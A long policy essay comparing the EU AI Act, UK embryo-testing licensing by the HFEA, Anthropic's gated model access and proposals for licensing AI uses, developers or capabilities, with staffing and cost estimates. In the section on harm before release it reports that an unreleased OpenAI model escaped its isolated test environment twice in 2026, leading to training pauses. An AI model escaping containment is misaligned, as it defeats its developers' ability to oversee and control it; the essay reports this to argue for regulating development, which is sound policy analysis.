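The EU AI Act became law in 2024 and applies in stages. It mostly sorts systems by use, so the same software can face a ban, a long list of duties or almost no rules. Most duties fall on the provider, the Act's term for a company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name. The provider may have trained the underlying model or built on someone else's.

| Group | What puts a system or model in it | What the Act requires | Applies from |
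|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | A banned use, such as social scoring | No sale or use | 2 February 2025; two newer bans from 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | A listed purpose in one of eight areas | Safety duties and an assessment, usually by the provider | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products (Annex I) | A safety role in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Safety duties, checked through the product's own procedure | 2 August 2028 |
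| Transparency | Chatbots and AI-generated media | Telling people that AI is involved | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for labelling by older systems |
| General-purpose models | What the model can do, whatever its use | Documentation; risk controls for the most capable | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

A spam filter belongs to none of these groups and faces almost no duties under the Act.

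Whether an AI system is banned can depend on how it is used. Employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. If a shop uses the same software on its customers, this ban doesn't apply, though the software counts as high-risk. Authorities have to judge each case on its facts, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from Germany's AI regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

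The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added the two newest bans to the Act in July, and both deal with systems that have lawful and unlawful uses. One covers "nudification" apps, which make realistic sexual images of real people without their consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Neither ban stops a company from developing a model that can depict bodies realistically, which medical simulations also need.

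A provider breaks the law if it sells a system meant for making such material, or if users could foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without much technical work and the provider has not installed adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system to make the material deliberately, so an accidental image doesn't count. This seems a sensible rule for general-purpose systems, because liability depends on the deployer's purpose and the provider's precautions. The bans are only days old, so nobody knows yet how well they work.

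### Which uses count as high-risk?

Annex III of the EU AI Act covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. As Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems* explains, a system is high-risk if it is used in one of these areas for a purpose the annex lists. For example, a tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but one that books interview rooms is not.

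The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafted guidelines in 2026 to help companies classify their AI systems, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. In one of the Commission's examples, a system recommends which vacancies to show jobseekers and which jobseekers to refer to employers. It counts as high-risk because it directly affects people's access to jobs.

A system on the EU's high-risk list is exempt if it doesn't materially influence a decision, for example because it only does a narrow clerical task. The provider makes this judgement itself, but must record its reasons and register the system in an EU database. A listed system that profiles individuals is never exempt, according to *High risk AI systems* by AKOS, Slovenia's regulator.

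The provider also decides its system's "intended purpose" under the Act, which authorities work out from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. Suppose an employer pastes 200 CVs into an ordinary chatbot and asks for a shortlist. If the chatbot's developer never offered it for recruitment, the developer probably has no high-risk duties. The employer may have those duties instead, because anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk legally becomes its provider.

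The original provider normally has to give the new provider documents and technical access. Under the text on EUR-Lex, however, it doesn't have to do this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the chatbot's terms of use could therefore leave the employer with duties it has little means of meeting.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* lets the Commission add a use to Annex III without a new law. The use must fall within one of the annex's eight areas and be at least as risky as the uses already listed. The Commission must consider, among other things, whether people can opt out of the system's decisions, whether anyone can reverse the harm, and how much good the system does. It can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block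 any change within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

The Commission can add new uses to the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, but only within the areas already listed, just as the HFEA can approve new diseases but not new purposes. Article 7, which gives the Commission this power, applies only from 2 December 2027, so the Commission apparently can't update the list before the duties attached to it begin.

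### Who checks a high-risk system?

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, train it on suitable data, keep records and make sure people can oversee it. Before selling the system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to confirm that it has met these requirements. In seven of the eight Annex III areas, the provider does this without any outside body, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. Under the procedure in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documents, and verifies that it developed the system as those documents describe.

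Biometrics is the exception, because a provider of a biometric system needs an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to certify products, unless it has fully applied the official technical standards. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other areas, but it must consider whether notified bodies could handle the work. Providers must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

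The Digital Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office a role that comes close to licensing. If a high-risk system needs an outside assessment, and the same company made both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on, the AI Office must have the system tested before it goes on sale. A notified body does the testing on the Commission's behalf, and the company pays. The role will probably cover few systems for now, because it excludes AI in regulated products and, of the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones can need outside assessment.

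None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready in time. EU legislators postponed these duties by 16 months in a law that took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

The delay matters because the Act generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin. The exemption also covers new copies of a system and lasts until its design changes significantly. A company with a recruitment tool nearly ready in autumn 2027 will therefore have a good reason to release it before the duties begin. Even exempt systems must comply by 2 August 2030 if they are intended for public authorities.

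### How does the Act differ from a licence?

Under the EU AI Act, most high-risk systems don't need approval from anyone outside the company, and a use that the Act doesn't list is lawful. In the UK, embryo testing is unlawful unless the regulator has authorised it.

Parliament set the purposes for which embryos may be tested, whereas under the AI Act a provider states the purpose of its own system and then works out which duties follow.

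European authorities mostly act after a product is on sale. They can order a company to correct or withdraw a system and, unlike the HFEA, they can impose fines. The maximum fine for a large company that breaches the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act is therefore weaker than an HFEA licence before a product goes on sale but, at least on paper, has a better range of penalties afterwards.

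One part of the Act works much like the rules on embryo testing. Article 5, in AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent a terrorist attack or another serious threat to life, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, although in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours. EU legislators thus combined a closed list with prior permission, but for a use with few users, all of them working for the state.

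### General-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 draft of the Act had no special rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during negotiations that overlapped with the release of ChatGPT. These rules are separate from the Act's tiers, which are based on use. They require every provider of a general-purpose model to document it and give the companies that build on it the information they need.

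Providers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce any risk of large-scale harm, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, regardless of how the model is used.

Only the Commission can enforce these rules. Its full powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. A developer doesn't need permission to release a model, but the Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model itself, order the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

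The EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models partly address Lord Clement-Jones's objection to governing AI only by its uses, since the Commission can act on a model however people use it. But the Act generally excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market, when some of the dangers he had in mind could arise.

Supervision still depends partly on whether the same company built the model and the system. The AI Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. If another firm builds a recruitment tool on that model, national authorities supervise the tool and the Commission supervises the model.

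### What British regulators do about AI

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. The government expects the existing regulators in each field to apply five broad principles covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to challenge decisions. In November 2025 the HFEA's board considered what this approach meant for fertility clinics.

Suppose a clinic buys software that examines pictures of embryos and suggests which one to transfer. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates the software as a medical device, and the Information Commissioner's Office protects the patients' data. Professional regulators hold the doctor and the embryologist responsible for the decisions they make using the software. The HFEA's inspectors can ask the clinic to show that it validated the software, assessed the risks, trained its staff and kept a person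 in charge.

The inspectors can't judge the software itself. According to the board paper, the HFEA doesn't have "the in-house expertise to assess the underlying algorithm" and relies on the MHRA to state whether an AI tool is safe or effective. But embryo-assessment software is currently a Class I device, the lowest risk class, so the manufacturer certifies it and then registers it with the MHRA. No outside body has to test the software before a clinic uses it on patients.

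The first couple to need a genetic test for a rare disease must wait about three months while a committee and a peer reviewer consider it, but software that helps to choose among the same couple's embryos needs only its maker's certificate and a registration. The difference is partly justified, because ranking embryos by appearance doesn't raise the same worries about disability or designer babies. But the lighter rules for software do nothing to protect patients from products that don't work. The HFEA's scientific advisers have given time-lapse imaging, which uses AI to grade embryos, a "black" rating because it seems to make no difference to the chance of a birth.

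Board members were uneasy about the arrangement, according to the HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority meeting on 19 November 2025* (2025). The chair of the scientific committee described continuing confusion about who regulates what. Another member suggested writing to a national commission on AI in healthcare, which the health department had set up two months earlier. The board agreed that the issue needed attention now and asked staff for a plan for the next few years. The MHRA is revising its rules on software, so embryo-assessment tools may later move to a class that requires an outside check.

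The members also heard that the HFEA's Statutory Approvals Committee had considered using AI to help review the approved list. On a third of the conditions, the AI made mistakes about how recessive diseases are inherited and which medical specialism they belong to. Newer models may do better. The committee could spot these errors because its members know genetics, but the HFEA has no comparable knowledge of how an embryo-ranking algorithm works.

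Parliament has not passed a general AI law. The HFEA's paper mentioned the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, but that was a private member's bill, which rarely passes without government support. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill, but the prime minister, Andy Burnham, indicated that international principles should come first (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, December 2026). For now, the rules for a British company depend mostly on which regulator covers its product, and some products aren't clearly covered by any.

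### Approval by intended use

The EU's idea of an intended purpose comes from product safety law, and medical devices are an example of how it works when an outside body is involved. A manufacturer states what its device is for, and the device's class depends on that purpose and the risk. British manufacturers of most Class I devices certify their own products, but for higher classes an approved body has to examine the evidence. The resulting mark means that the device does what its maker says and is acceptably safe for that purpose. A company that sells software for finding tumours in adults' scans would normally need new evidence before selling it for children's scans.

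A general-purpose model fits medical device regulation badly, because its developer may not give it any medical purpose. In *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), Johan Ordish, who then led the MHRA's work on software and AI, wrote that a general model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but that a model adapted for medicine or aimed at medical use probably is one. In the United States, the FDA's definition of a device also depends on intended use.

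A simple app that its maker sells as a symptom checker is probably a medical device, while a far more capable chatbot that answers the same questions about chest pain may not be. Regulators can disregard a disclaimer if the company's advertising contradicts it, but they would struggle to treat every chatbot as a device just because patients ask it about their health.

Approval by intended use also restricts sellers more than users. Doctors can generally use a device for a purpose its maker never claimed, on their own responsibility. British fertility clinics can't do this with embryo tests, because the law applies to how the clinic uses the test, regardless of what the testing company claims.

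### Anthropic's private licence

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, which are the same underlying model according to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

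A bank's security team may want a model to look for ways into the bank's own computers, and a criminal would want the same help. The model's answer could be identical, so the company providing the model has to consider who is asking and why. Similarly, a British clinic has to consider why a couple wants to know an embryo's sex.

In some respects, Anthropic's process for granting access to Mythos is closer to an HFEA licence than most of the AI Act is. An organisation must apply, and Anthropic can refuse. The approval seems more like a clinic's general licence than permission to test for a particular disease, because an approved organisation could use the model for many tasks.

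The main difference is that Anthropic chose the purposes itself and can change them without asking a legislature. A clinic can challenge an HFEA refusal before an appeals committee and then in court, but an organisation has no comparable right if Anthropic turns it down. It can apply again or try a competitor, which may be enough for a large bank but not for a small laboratory with an unusual project. Anthropic also earns money from the customers it admits, although a serious misuse of Mythos would damage its reputation.

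A company that licenses its own model has some advantages over a public agency. It knows the model, can often see how customers use it, and can quickly cut off a customer's access. The HFEA has none of these advantages with the software that clinics buy. But Anthropic can make rules only for its own models, so an applicant it refuses might turn to an open-weight model with weaker safeguards.

### Proposals for public licences

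In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that would classify algorithms by their design, complexity and potential for harm. The agency would keep the most dangerous ones off the market until their makers had shown that they were safe and effective, and it could restrict how people used them. Of the better-known proposals, this is probably the closest to the HFEA's licensing system. Tutt's proposal suits an algorithm with a definite job, such as driving a car, because a regulator can define what counts as effective.

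Most later proposals concern licensing models or their developers. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly in the most capable models, that developers have trouble preventing misuse after release, and that such models can spread quickly. They recommended safety standards, a duty to report to the government, and stronger enforcement, possibly including licences to deploy the most capable models or even to develop them. If nobody knows in advance what a model can do, a regulator will struggle to list its permitted uses.

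In September 2023, two US senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework under which an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would have to test its models before release, manage their risks and report incidents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told their Senate subcommittee that May that a new agency should license the most capable models. The framework was only an outline, and Congress did not turn it into law.

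ControlAI, a campaign group, wants much stricter rules. Its plan, *A Narrow Path* (2024), would prohibit developing superintelligence for 20 years and require licences for large data centres, for training powerful models and for some new applications of those models. A model's use would still matter, but only after the model itself had passed a check.

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Outside evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said it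 would rewrite that wording, which it called "not precise enough".

A company applying for a licence has to show that it qualifies, whereas Anthropic's bill would put the burden of proof on the government, even though the company usually knows far more about its own model. The government would also have to show that a catastrophe is "imminent", and officials may have good reason to worry about a model long before they can do that. The test would not cover lesser harms, such as a model screening job applicants unfairly.

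There is a reasonable case for involving a judge, because a government that can withhold a licence can use that power to punish a company it dislikes or protect a rival, and a court is a check on both. British fertility law also provides this check, but only after the regulator has acted. The HFEA closed the Homerton clinic, which could then have challenged the decision. Under Anthropic's bill, a model would presumably stay on sale until the government had persuaded a judge.

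## Would a UK-style licence for each use work for AI models?

A licence for each use could probably work for AI in hospitals, but would probably fail if Parliament applied it to AI in general. The HFEA decides a few dozen embryo-testing applications a year, most from five clinics, and each clinic keeps its embryos in its own freezers. There are far more AI deployers, and many rent a model that somebody else runs. A use licence also comes too late to prevent harm that arises while a developer is training or testing a model, as happened at OpenAI in 2026.

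### The best version of the licence

A fair test of UK-style licensing for AI would assume a well-designed scheme without the HFEA's known faults. The law would cover organisations that use AI to advise other people or make decisions about them, such as hospitals, banks and employers. Someone who asks a chatbot to plan a holiday would not need a licence, just as the 1990 Act regulates clinics and not patients.

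Each organisation would hold a deployer's licence and name a responsible person. The equivalent person in a fertility clinic has heavy duties but no formal power over the owners, so an AI law should give the responsible person the power to switch the system off.

Parliament would list the permitted purposes without specifying how the technology works. The rules on mitochondrial donation show why. They name two permitted techniques, and *The regulation of scientific developments*, a June 2022 HFEA discussion paper, points out that clinics could not use a third even if it worked better. An AI law that named a type of model would probably go out of date much faster.

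A committee would then approve specific uses within each purpose and publish them, much as the Statutory Approvals Committee does with diseases. Any licensed deployer that met an approval's conditions could rely on it. For the riskiest uses, each deployer would need its own approval. Mitochondrial donation works similarly, since the law requires a separate licence for each patient (HFEA minutes).

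The committee should also be able to give a new use trial approval, which the HFEA largely can't do, and withdraw it if the results are poor. In the 2022 paper, HFEA staff suggested a regulatory sandbox, which would let a clinic use something new in a limited and closely monitored setting.

### A model that advises on medication

Suppose a hospital wants a model to read patients' records and advise its pharmacists on medicines. An elderly patient takes warfarin to prevent blood clots, and a doctor has just prescribed the antibiotic clarithromycin for his chest infection. Together the two drugs can cause dangerous bleeding. The model should flag the interaction and suggest a different antibiotic or more frequent blood tests.

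Parliament's list might include "advising a health professional on the choice or dose of a medicine". The committee's approval would be narrower and might cover adults on general wards, with a pharmacist accepting or rejecting each suggestion. Advising on medicines for children would be a separate use, because their doses differ and the evidence would have to come from children.

The hospital's application might go like this (the numbers are only illustrative):

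| Stage | What the hospital does | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | Names the responsible person, the model and its version, the patients covered, and what staff will do when the model is wrong or offline | Licensing staff and an independent pharmacologist |
| Testing | Runs the model on 2,000 past cases with agreed answers, then for eight weeks on live cases without showing staff its advice | The regulator, which keeps some test cases secret so that nobody can train a model on them |
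| Recording | Logs each suggestion, the information behind it, whether the pharmacist accepted it, and any harm to the patient | The responsible person, every month |
| Inspection | Opens its logs and reruns the secret cases | Inspectors, every two years and sometimes unannounced |

The logs would probably be the most useful part, because they could show whether anyone checks the model's advice. If a pharmacist accepts 998 of 1,000 suggestions and spends two seconds on each, the pharmacist isn't really checking them, even if the licence applicant promised that pharmacists would.

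The regulator would also need a rule for updates, because a developer may change a model several times a year. If every change required a new application, the hospital would spend most of its time waiting for approval, but if updates never required one, it would end up using a model the committee hadn't approved. A reasonable compromise is for the hospital to rerun the secret cases after each update and apply again only if the results get worse or the use changes.

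The HFEA gives newly approved treatment processes an initial review period of two years, after which clinics send back their data. Two years is too long for a medication model, so the first review might come after six months. If the hospital later wanted the model to change doses without a pharmacist, it would need separate approval for that use.

Existing law on medical devices mostly governs what the seller claims and does. This licence would also give a regulator evidence about how a particular hospital uses the product, and a named person to hold responsible.

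### Do the conditions behind the UK system hold?

The HFEA's committee deals with few applicants. At the end of 2025, 66 centres had permission to test embryos, but the committee considered applications from only 12 of them that year. The five centres with NHS contracts for this testing sent 49 of the 57 applications (HFEA board papers). The committee therefore mostly hears from teams that know what it expects. By contrast, England alone has about 6,000 general practices and 10,000 community pharmacies, any of which might want a medication model, and a licence for recruitment tools could involve almost any employer.

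Clinics also control the embryos that the law regulates. An embryo stays frozen until somebody thaws it, so a clinic can prevent its use by refusing to transfer it. A hospital that rents a model has less control, because the model usually runs on the developer's or a cloud company's computers and the developer can change it overnight. The hospital does control access to its own records, and a medication tool is much less useful without them. But an AI model is a file, and the UK system controls files badly, though it controls embryos well. Patients have already taken embryo data out of British clinics and sent it to American companies.

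Licensing by use also works better if an inspector can tell one use from another. A button marked "check this dose" in the hospital's prescribing software leaves little doubt about its use. In a general chat window, a doctor might ask for help with a discharge letter, and the model might flag a dose in it that looks too high. The doctor didn't ask for medication advice but would be foolish to ignore it. Inspectors could license the button fairly easily, but it is much harder to say what a licence for the chat window would cover.

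Applications for embryo testing have so far grown slowly enough for a part-time committee to handle. The committee's total workload rose from 70 items in 2024 to 87 in 2025, with much of the pressure coming in May 2025, when clinics submitted 16 applications for PGT-M. The committee was still getting through its agendas comfortably, but the increase led staff to offer the board several ways to add capacity, including co-opting extra members. An AI regulator would have so many more applications that 17 extra items in a year would be negligible.

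Outcomes are fairly easy to see in IVF, where a clinic learns within about nine months whether a transfer led to a birth. If an embryo test missed the disease it was meant to detect, the family will often find out. The results of an AI model's medication advice are harder to interpret, because some patients on warfarin bleed regardless of the advice. The regulator would need to compare wards that use the model with wards that don't. The hospital would at least have the model's logs, whereas a rejected job applicant may never learn that a model was involved.

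Davies and Smakman (2024), in *New rules?*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, looked at how the UK regulates medicines, finance and carbon emissions. They concluded that regulators should keep monitoring AI systems after release, because the systems can change with new data. But they found that some existing regimes do this rather badly, partly for lack of resources.

Parliament had argued about embryos for decades before it wrote the list of permitted purposes, and by then most of the main limits were familiar. Medicine has similar limits, such as rules on who may prescribe, but other fields don't. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives bans on AI legal advice as an example of protecting the status quo at the expense of progress, while many lawyers would call them consumer protection. Parliament would have to settle dozens of such arguments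 before it could write a closed list of permitted AI uses.

A medication tool inside a hospital's prescribing software meets several of these conditions reasonably well, but a general assistant on every employee's laptop meets hardly any.

### What would 10,000 applications a year need?

Nobody knows how many applications an AI regulator would receive. Ten thousand a year is a round number for testing the idea, but it is not far-fetched. If every general practice in England applied for two uses in the same year, they would submit about 12,000 applications.

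The crudest way to estimate the staff needed is to scale up the HFEA. In 2025 it decided 392 licensing items of every kind, from embryo tests to changes of address, and it has the equivalent of 85 full-time staff. That is about 4.6 items per person, so 10,000 items would need roughly 2,170 people. This is probably too high, because HFEA staff do a lot besides licensing. In 2025–26, for example, they handled 1,698 requests for information from donors, donor-conceived people and parents, according to the HFEA's *Annual report and accounts 2025-2026* (2026). On the other hand, a third of the 392 items were import certificates, which are presumably quick to issue.

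A better method is to estimate the work itself. There seems to be no public figure for how much staff time an HFEA application takes, so the table varies it. It assumes that:

- each person works 220 days a year
- there are 5,000 licensed deployers, and inspectors visit each of them every two years
- lawyers, IT and management add a third to the staff
- each person costs £103,000 a year, which is the HFEA's forecast spending for 2025–26 (£8.8 million) divided by its staff

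| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff days per application | 1 for 8,000 routine cases, 10 for the other 2,000 | 10 | 20 |
| Staff days per inspection | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Staff needed | 320 | 760 | 1,520 |
| Cost per year | £33 million | £78 million | £156 million |

In the middle case of 10,000 applications a year, applications take up 100,000 staff days and inspections 25,000. At 220 working days per person, that requires about 570 people, or 760 with overheads. The same assumptions give about 210 staff for 1,000 applications a year and about 6,200 for 100,000.

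The UK could afford any of the three cases in the table. Its financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, employs about 5,000 people. Running the committee would be harder. The HFEA's committee meets 12 times a year and considered 87 items in 2025, or about seven per meeting. At that rate, 10,000 applications would need around 1,380 meetings a year, more than five every working day. Five members attend each meeting, and the HFEA expects each member to attend six a year, so the regulator would need about 1,150 committee members.

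It could manage with fewer than 80 if they sat twice a week for 45 weeks. But anyone sitting that often would be a professional adjudicator, whereas the HFEA's mix of part-time lay members and experts is one reason people trust it to make ethical decisions.

Each meeting also needs other people. The Fertility Exeter decision involved a specialist adviser, a lawyer, two licensing staff (HFEA minutes) and an independent expert reviewer. In May, the committee's chair stressed to the board the benefits of such reviewers, according to the HFEA's *Authority papers* (2026). If each expert reviewed ten AI applications a year, the regulator would need 1,000 reviewers. They would have to understand both the model and the field, and have no financial tie to the applicant. The UK may not have that many people who meet these requirements and want the work.

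The HFEA avoids this problem by sharing approvals between centres. If each of the 66 centres had needed its own approval for each of the roughly 2,000 conditions on the list, the HFEA could have had to make as many as 132,000 decisions. An AI regulator could also share approvals, and this choice would affect its size more than any assumption in the table.

Shared approvals would be less useful for AI, however. Huntington's disease is the same in every clinic, but Davies and Smakman point out that an AI system's good results in one setting may be weak evidence of how it will perform in another. A medication model that does well in a London teaching hospital might do worse in a rural practice with older patients and less complete records. The regulator could ask each new deployer to run a short local test, which would be cheaper than a full application, but somebody would still need to check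 it.

Speed would be a problem even with enough staff. If a developer replaced its model every four months, a committee that took the HFEA's target of 60 working days would often approve a version that was soon to be replaced.

### Uses that nobody listed

One objection to licensing AI by use is that a closed list of purposes wouldn't describe what a general-purpose model can do. A nurse can ask an ordinary chatbot about a dose and get a useful answer, although nobody has licensed it for medication advice. The same model will help with thousands of other things that no committee has considered.

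Supporters can reply that the licence binds the hospital, whatever the model can do. British embryo law already works this way, since a clinic may not act on a forbidden result even if the testing company supplies it. A hospital can block general chatbots on its network, give staff an approved tool and discipline those who use something else. This is a good reply where employers are concerned, but it doesn't cover a nurse's own phone or patients at home.

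The licence could make matters worse if it delayed the approved tool for a year. Staff who find chatbots useful would keep using them and would have a reason to hide it, like the couples who don't tell a British clinic about their embryo scores. Whether unlicensed use does more harm than good depends on how often the advice is wrong and what people would have done without it. A patient who can't reach a pharmacist at night may be better off asking a chatbot than guessing.

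### Open-weight copies and foreign services

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't recall the copies, and a regulator can't count them. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which is one reason they want defences that don't depend on stopping models from spreading.

A use licence copes fairly well with open-weight models, at least when respectable organisations run them. A hospital that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would need the same licence as one that rented a model from OpenAI. The licence could be enforced because the hospital has an address, insurance and professional staff who could lose their registration. If anything, the hospital would have more control over its own copy than over a rented model, because nobody else could update it.

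A licence for each use would do almost nothing to stop people who hide from the regulator. A fraudster who uses an open-weight model to write scam emails will not apply for one. Fraud is already illegal, so using the model without a licence would at most add another charge.

Foreign services are a harder case because many of their users are law-abiding. A website in another country could offer medication advice to British patients without a licence. Fertility treatment has the same gap, and the HFEA's chief executive wrote in its annual report that digital and overseas services are changing how patients receive care. But a couple who want a forbidden embryo test have to pay an American company or fly to an American clinic, while someone who wants forbidden AI advice only has to visit a foreign website. The UK could order internet providers to block the worst sites, but nearly all foreign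 chatbots will discuss medicines, and no government is likely to block that many to enforce a licensing rule.

### Would licences protect the biggest companies?

In the middle case above, the regulator would have to charge about £7,800 per application to cover its costs. The applicant would spend more than that on testing and paperwork. A large developer could prepare the evidence once and offer its product to every hospital in the country. A start-up with one product might run out of money while it waited for a decision, and hospitals would have a reason to buy products already on the list. Davies and Smakman note that a few American companies already control most of the computing power and data that AI developers need.

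Embryo testing offers little evidence on whether licensing each use shuts out smaller providers. Five centres account for most applications, but they hold the NHS contracts, so their share doesn't show that licensing has shut anyone else out. Shared approvals protect small clinics by letting them rely on another centre's application. But the first applicant then does the work for everyone, which may be one reason so few centres apply.

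An AI regulator could reduce large companies' advantage by approving uses rather than brands. It would publish the standard that a medication model has to meet, run the secret test cases itself and accept any model that passed, including an open-weight one. It could also charge small firms less. Lower fees seem safer than giving the regulator a legal duty to promote innovation or competition, as some politicians would prefer. Davies and Smakman found that in other sectors such duties can weaken safety work without much benefit to the public. Large companies would still have some advantage, as they do in medicines, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the licence prevents.

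### Harm before any licensed use

A use licence starts to matter only when somebody uses a model, but in 2026 OpenAI had serious trouble with models it had not released.

On 18 August OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was slowing its most advanced training. The company was concerned about a security incident during testing that involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and about preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety policy. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that an unreleased model had escaped the isolated environment meant to contain it.

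OpenAI then tightened its security, but not enough. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the company had stopped training again after another escape. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, described separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. A licence for medication advice or recruitment would apply only at public release.

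Supporters of the British model could give a better answer to this than they usually do, because the 1990 Act licenses research as well as treatment. A scientist needs a research licence to study a human embryo even if no patient will ever benefit from the work, and 23 centres held one at the end of 2025 (HFEA). A faithful copy of the UK system would therefore license both the development and the deployment of AI.

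That answers the objection, but it also means accepting the main point. A developer training a model doesn't yet know everything it will be used for, or even everything it can do. The regulator would have to ask whether the company can contain the model and how the company would notice if something went wrong. A list of permitted purposes would help very little in answering either question.

OpenAI has moved some way towards prior permission. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, says that safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI would like the documents eventually to be full safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about the risks. However, OpenAI is writing this framework itself, whereas an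 HFEA research licence requires the agreement of somebody outside the laboratory.

### The alternatives

A government that wants more control over AI can attach the permission to something other than the use, or rely less on permission altogether.

| Approach | Who needs permission | Does it cover harm in training? | Does it cover open-weight copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for every use | Every deployer | No | Only when an identifiable organisation uses them |
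| Licence for developers | A small number of companies | Yes | Before release only |
| Licence by capability | Developers of models above a threshold | Yes, if they test early enough | Before release only |
| Use licence in a few fields | Hospitals and similar deployers | No | Only in those fields |
| Resilience | Nobody | Not directly | Yes, by limiting the damage |

The HFEA's system depends most on having few applicants, and licensing AI developers instead of each use would restore that condition. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a detailed British proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would turn the government's AI Security Institute into a regulator that licensed training runs above 10²⁵ computing operations, large data centres, and applications built on licensed models. Applications that didn't significantly increase a model's capabilities would be approved automatically.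 That would presumably include a medication tool that gave terrible advice, because giving bad advice doesn't make the model more capable. Licensing developers is therefore a poor substitute for checking how AI tools work in hospitals.

The amount of computation is also only a rough guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less of it. Licensing by capability tries to fix that by basing the rules on what a model can do. Like the 14-day rule, it avoids the need to list permitted uses, but a model's capabilities are harder to measure than an embryo's age. Even with full access to Astra, OpenAI could report only preliminary evidence that the model might have crossed its threshold. A regulator would have to act on similar evidence or let training continue while it waited for something firmer.

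A narrow version of the use licence looks much more practical than the full one. Parliament could confine it to a few fields where mistakes do severe harm and the deployers are easy to find and already inspected. Hospital prescribing and advice to judges on bail are good candidates. On the middle assumptions above, 300 applications a year would need about 18 staff, including overheads, if existing inspectors did the visits. Those inspectors would need technical help, because the HFEA is not the only regulator that lacks expertise in AI, as its staff noted in the 2022 paper. A shared team of specialists would make more sense than asking each agency to hire its own.

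Kapoor and colleagues think AI will transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and institutions than on the models. They want many defences against its risks, with resilience, "the most neglected component today", at the centre. In a hospital, resilience could mean prescribing software that blocks a tenfold overdose, whether it was suggested by a tired doctor, a licensed model or a chatbot on somebody's phone. Such software would protect patients against open-weight and foreign models, which a licence can't do.

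*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet. The comparison with electricity is useful here because nobody needs a licence for each use of electricity, but there are safety standards for wiring and special ones for life-support machines.

Resilience is less convincing as a complete policy. It can limit the damage from a bad dose, but it's hard to see how it would do the same for an applicant whom a biased model has rejected. It is also easy for AI companies to support, because it leaves most of the work to others. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". The money may do a great deal of good, but committing it doesn't require OpenAI to get permission before training or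 releasing a model.

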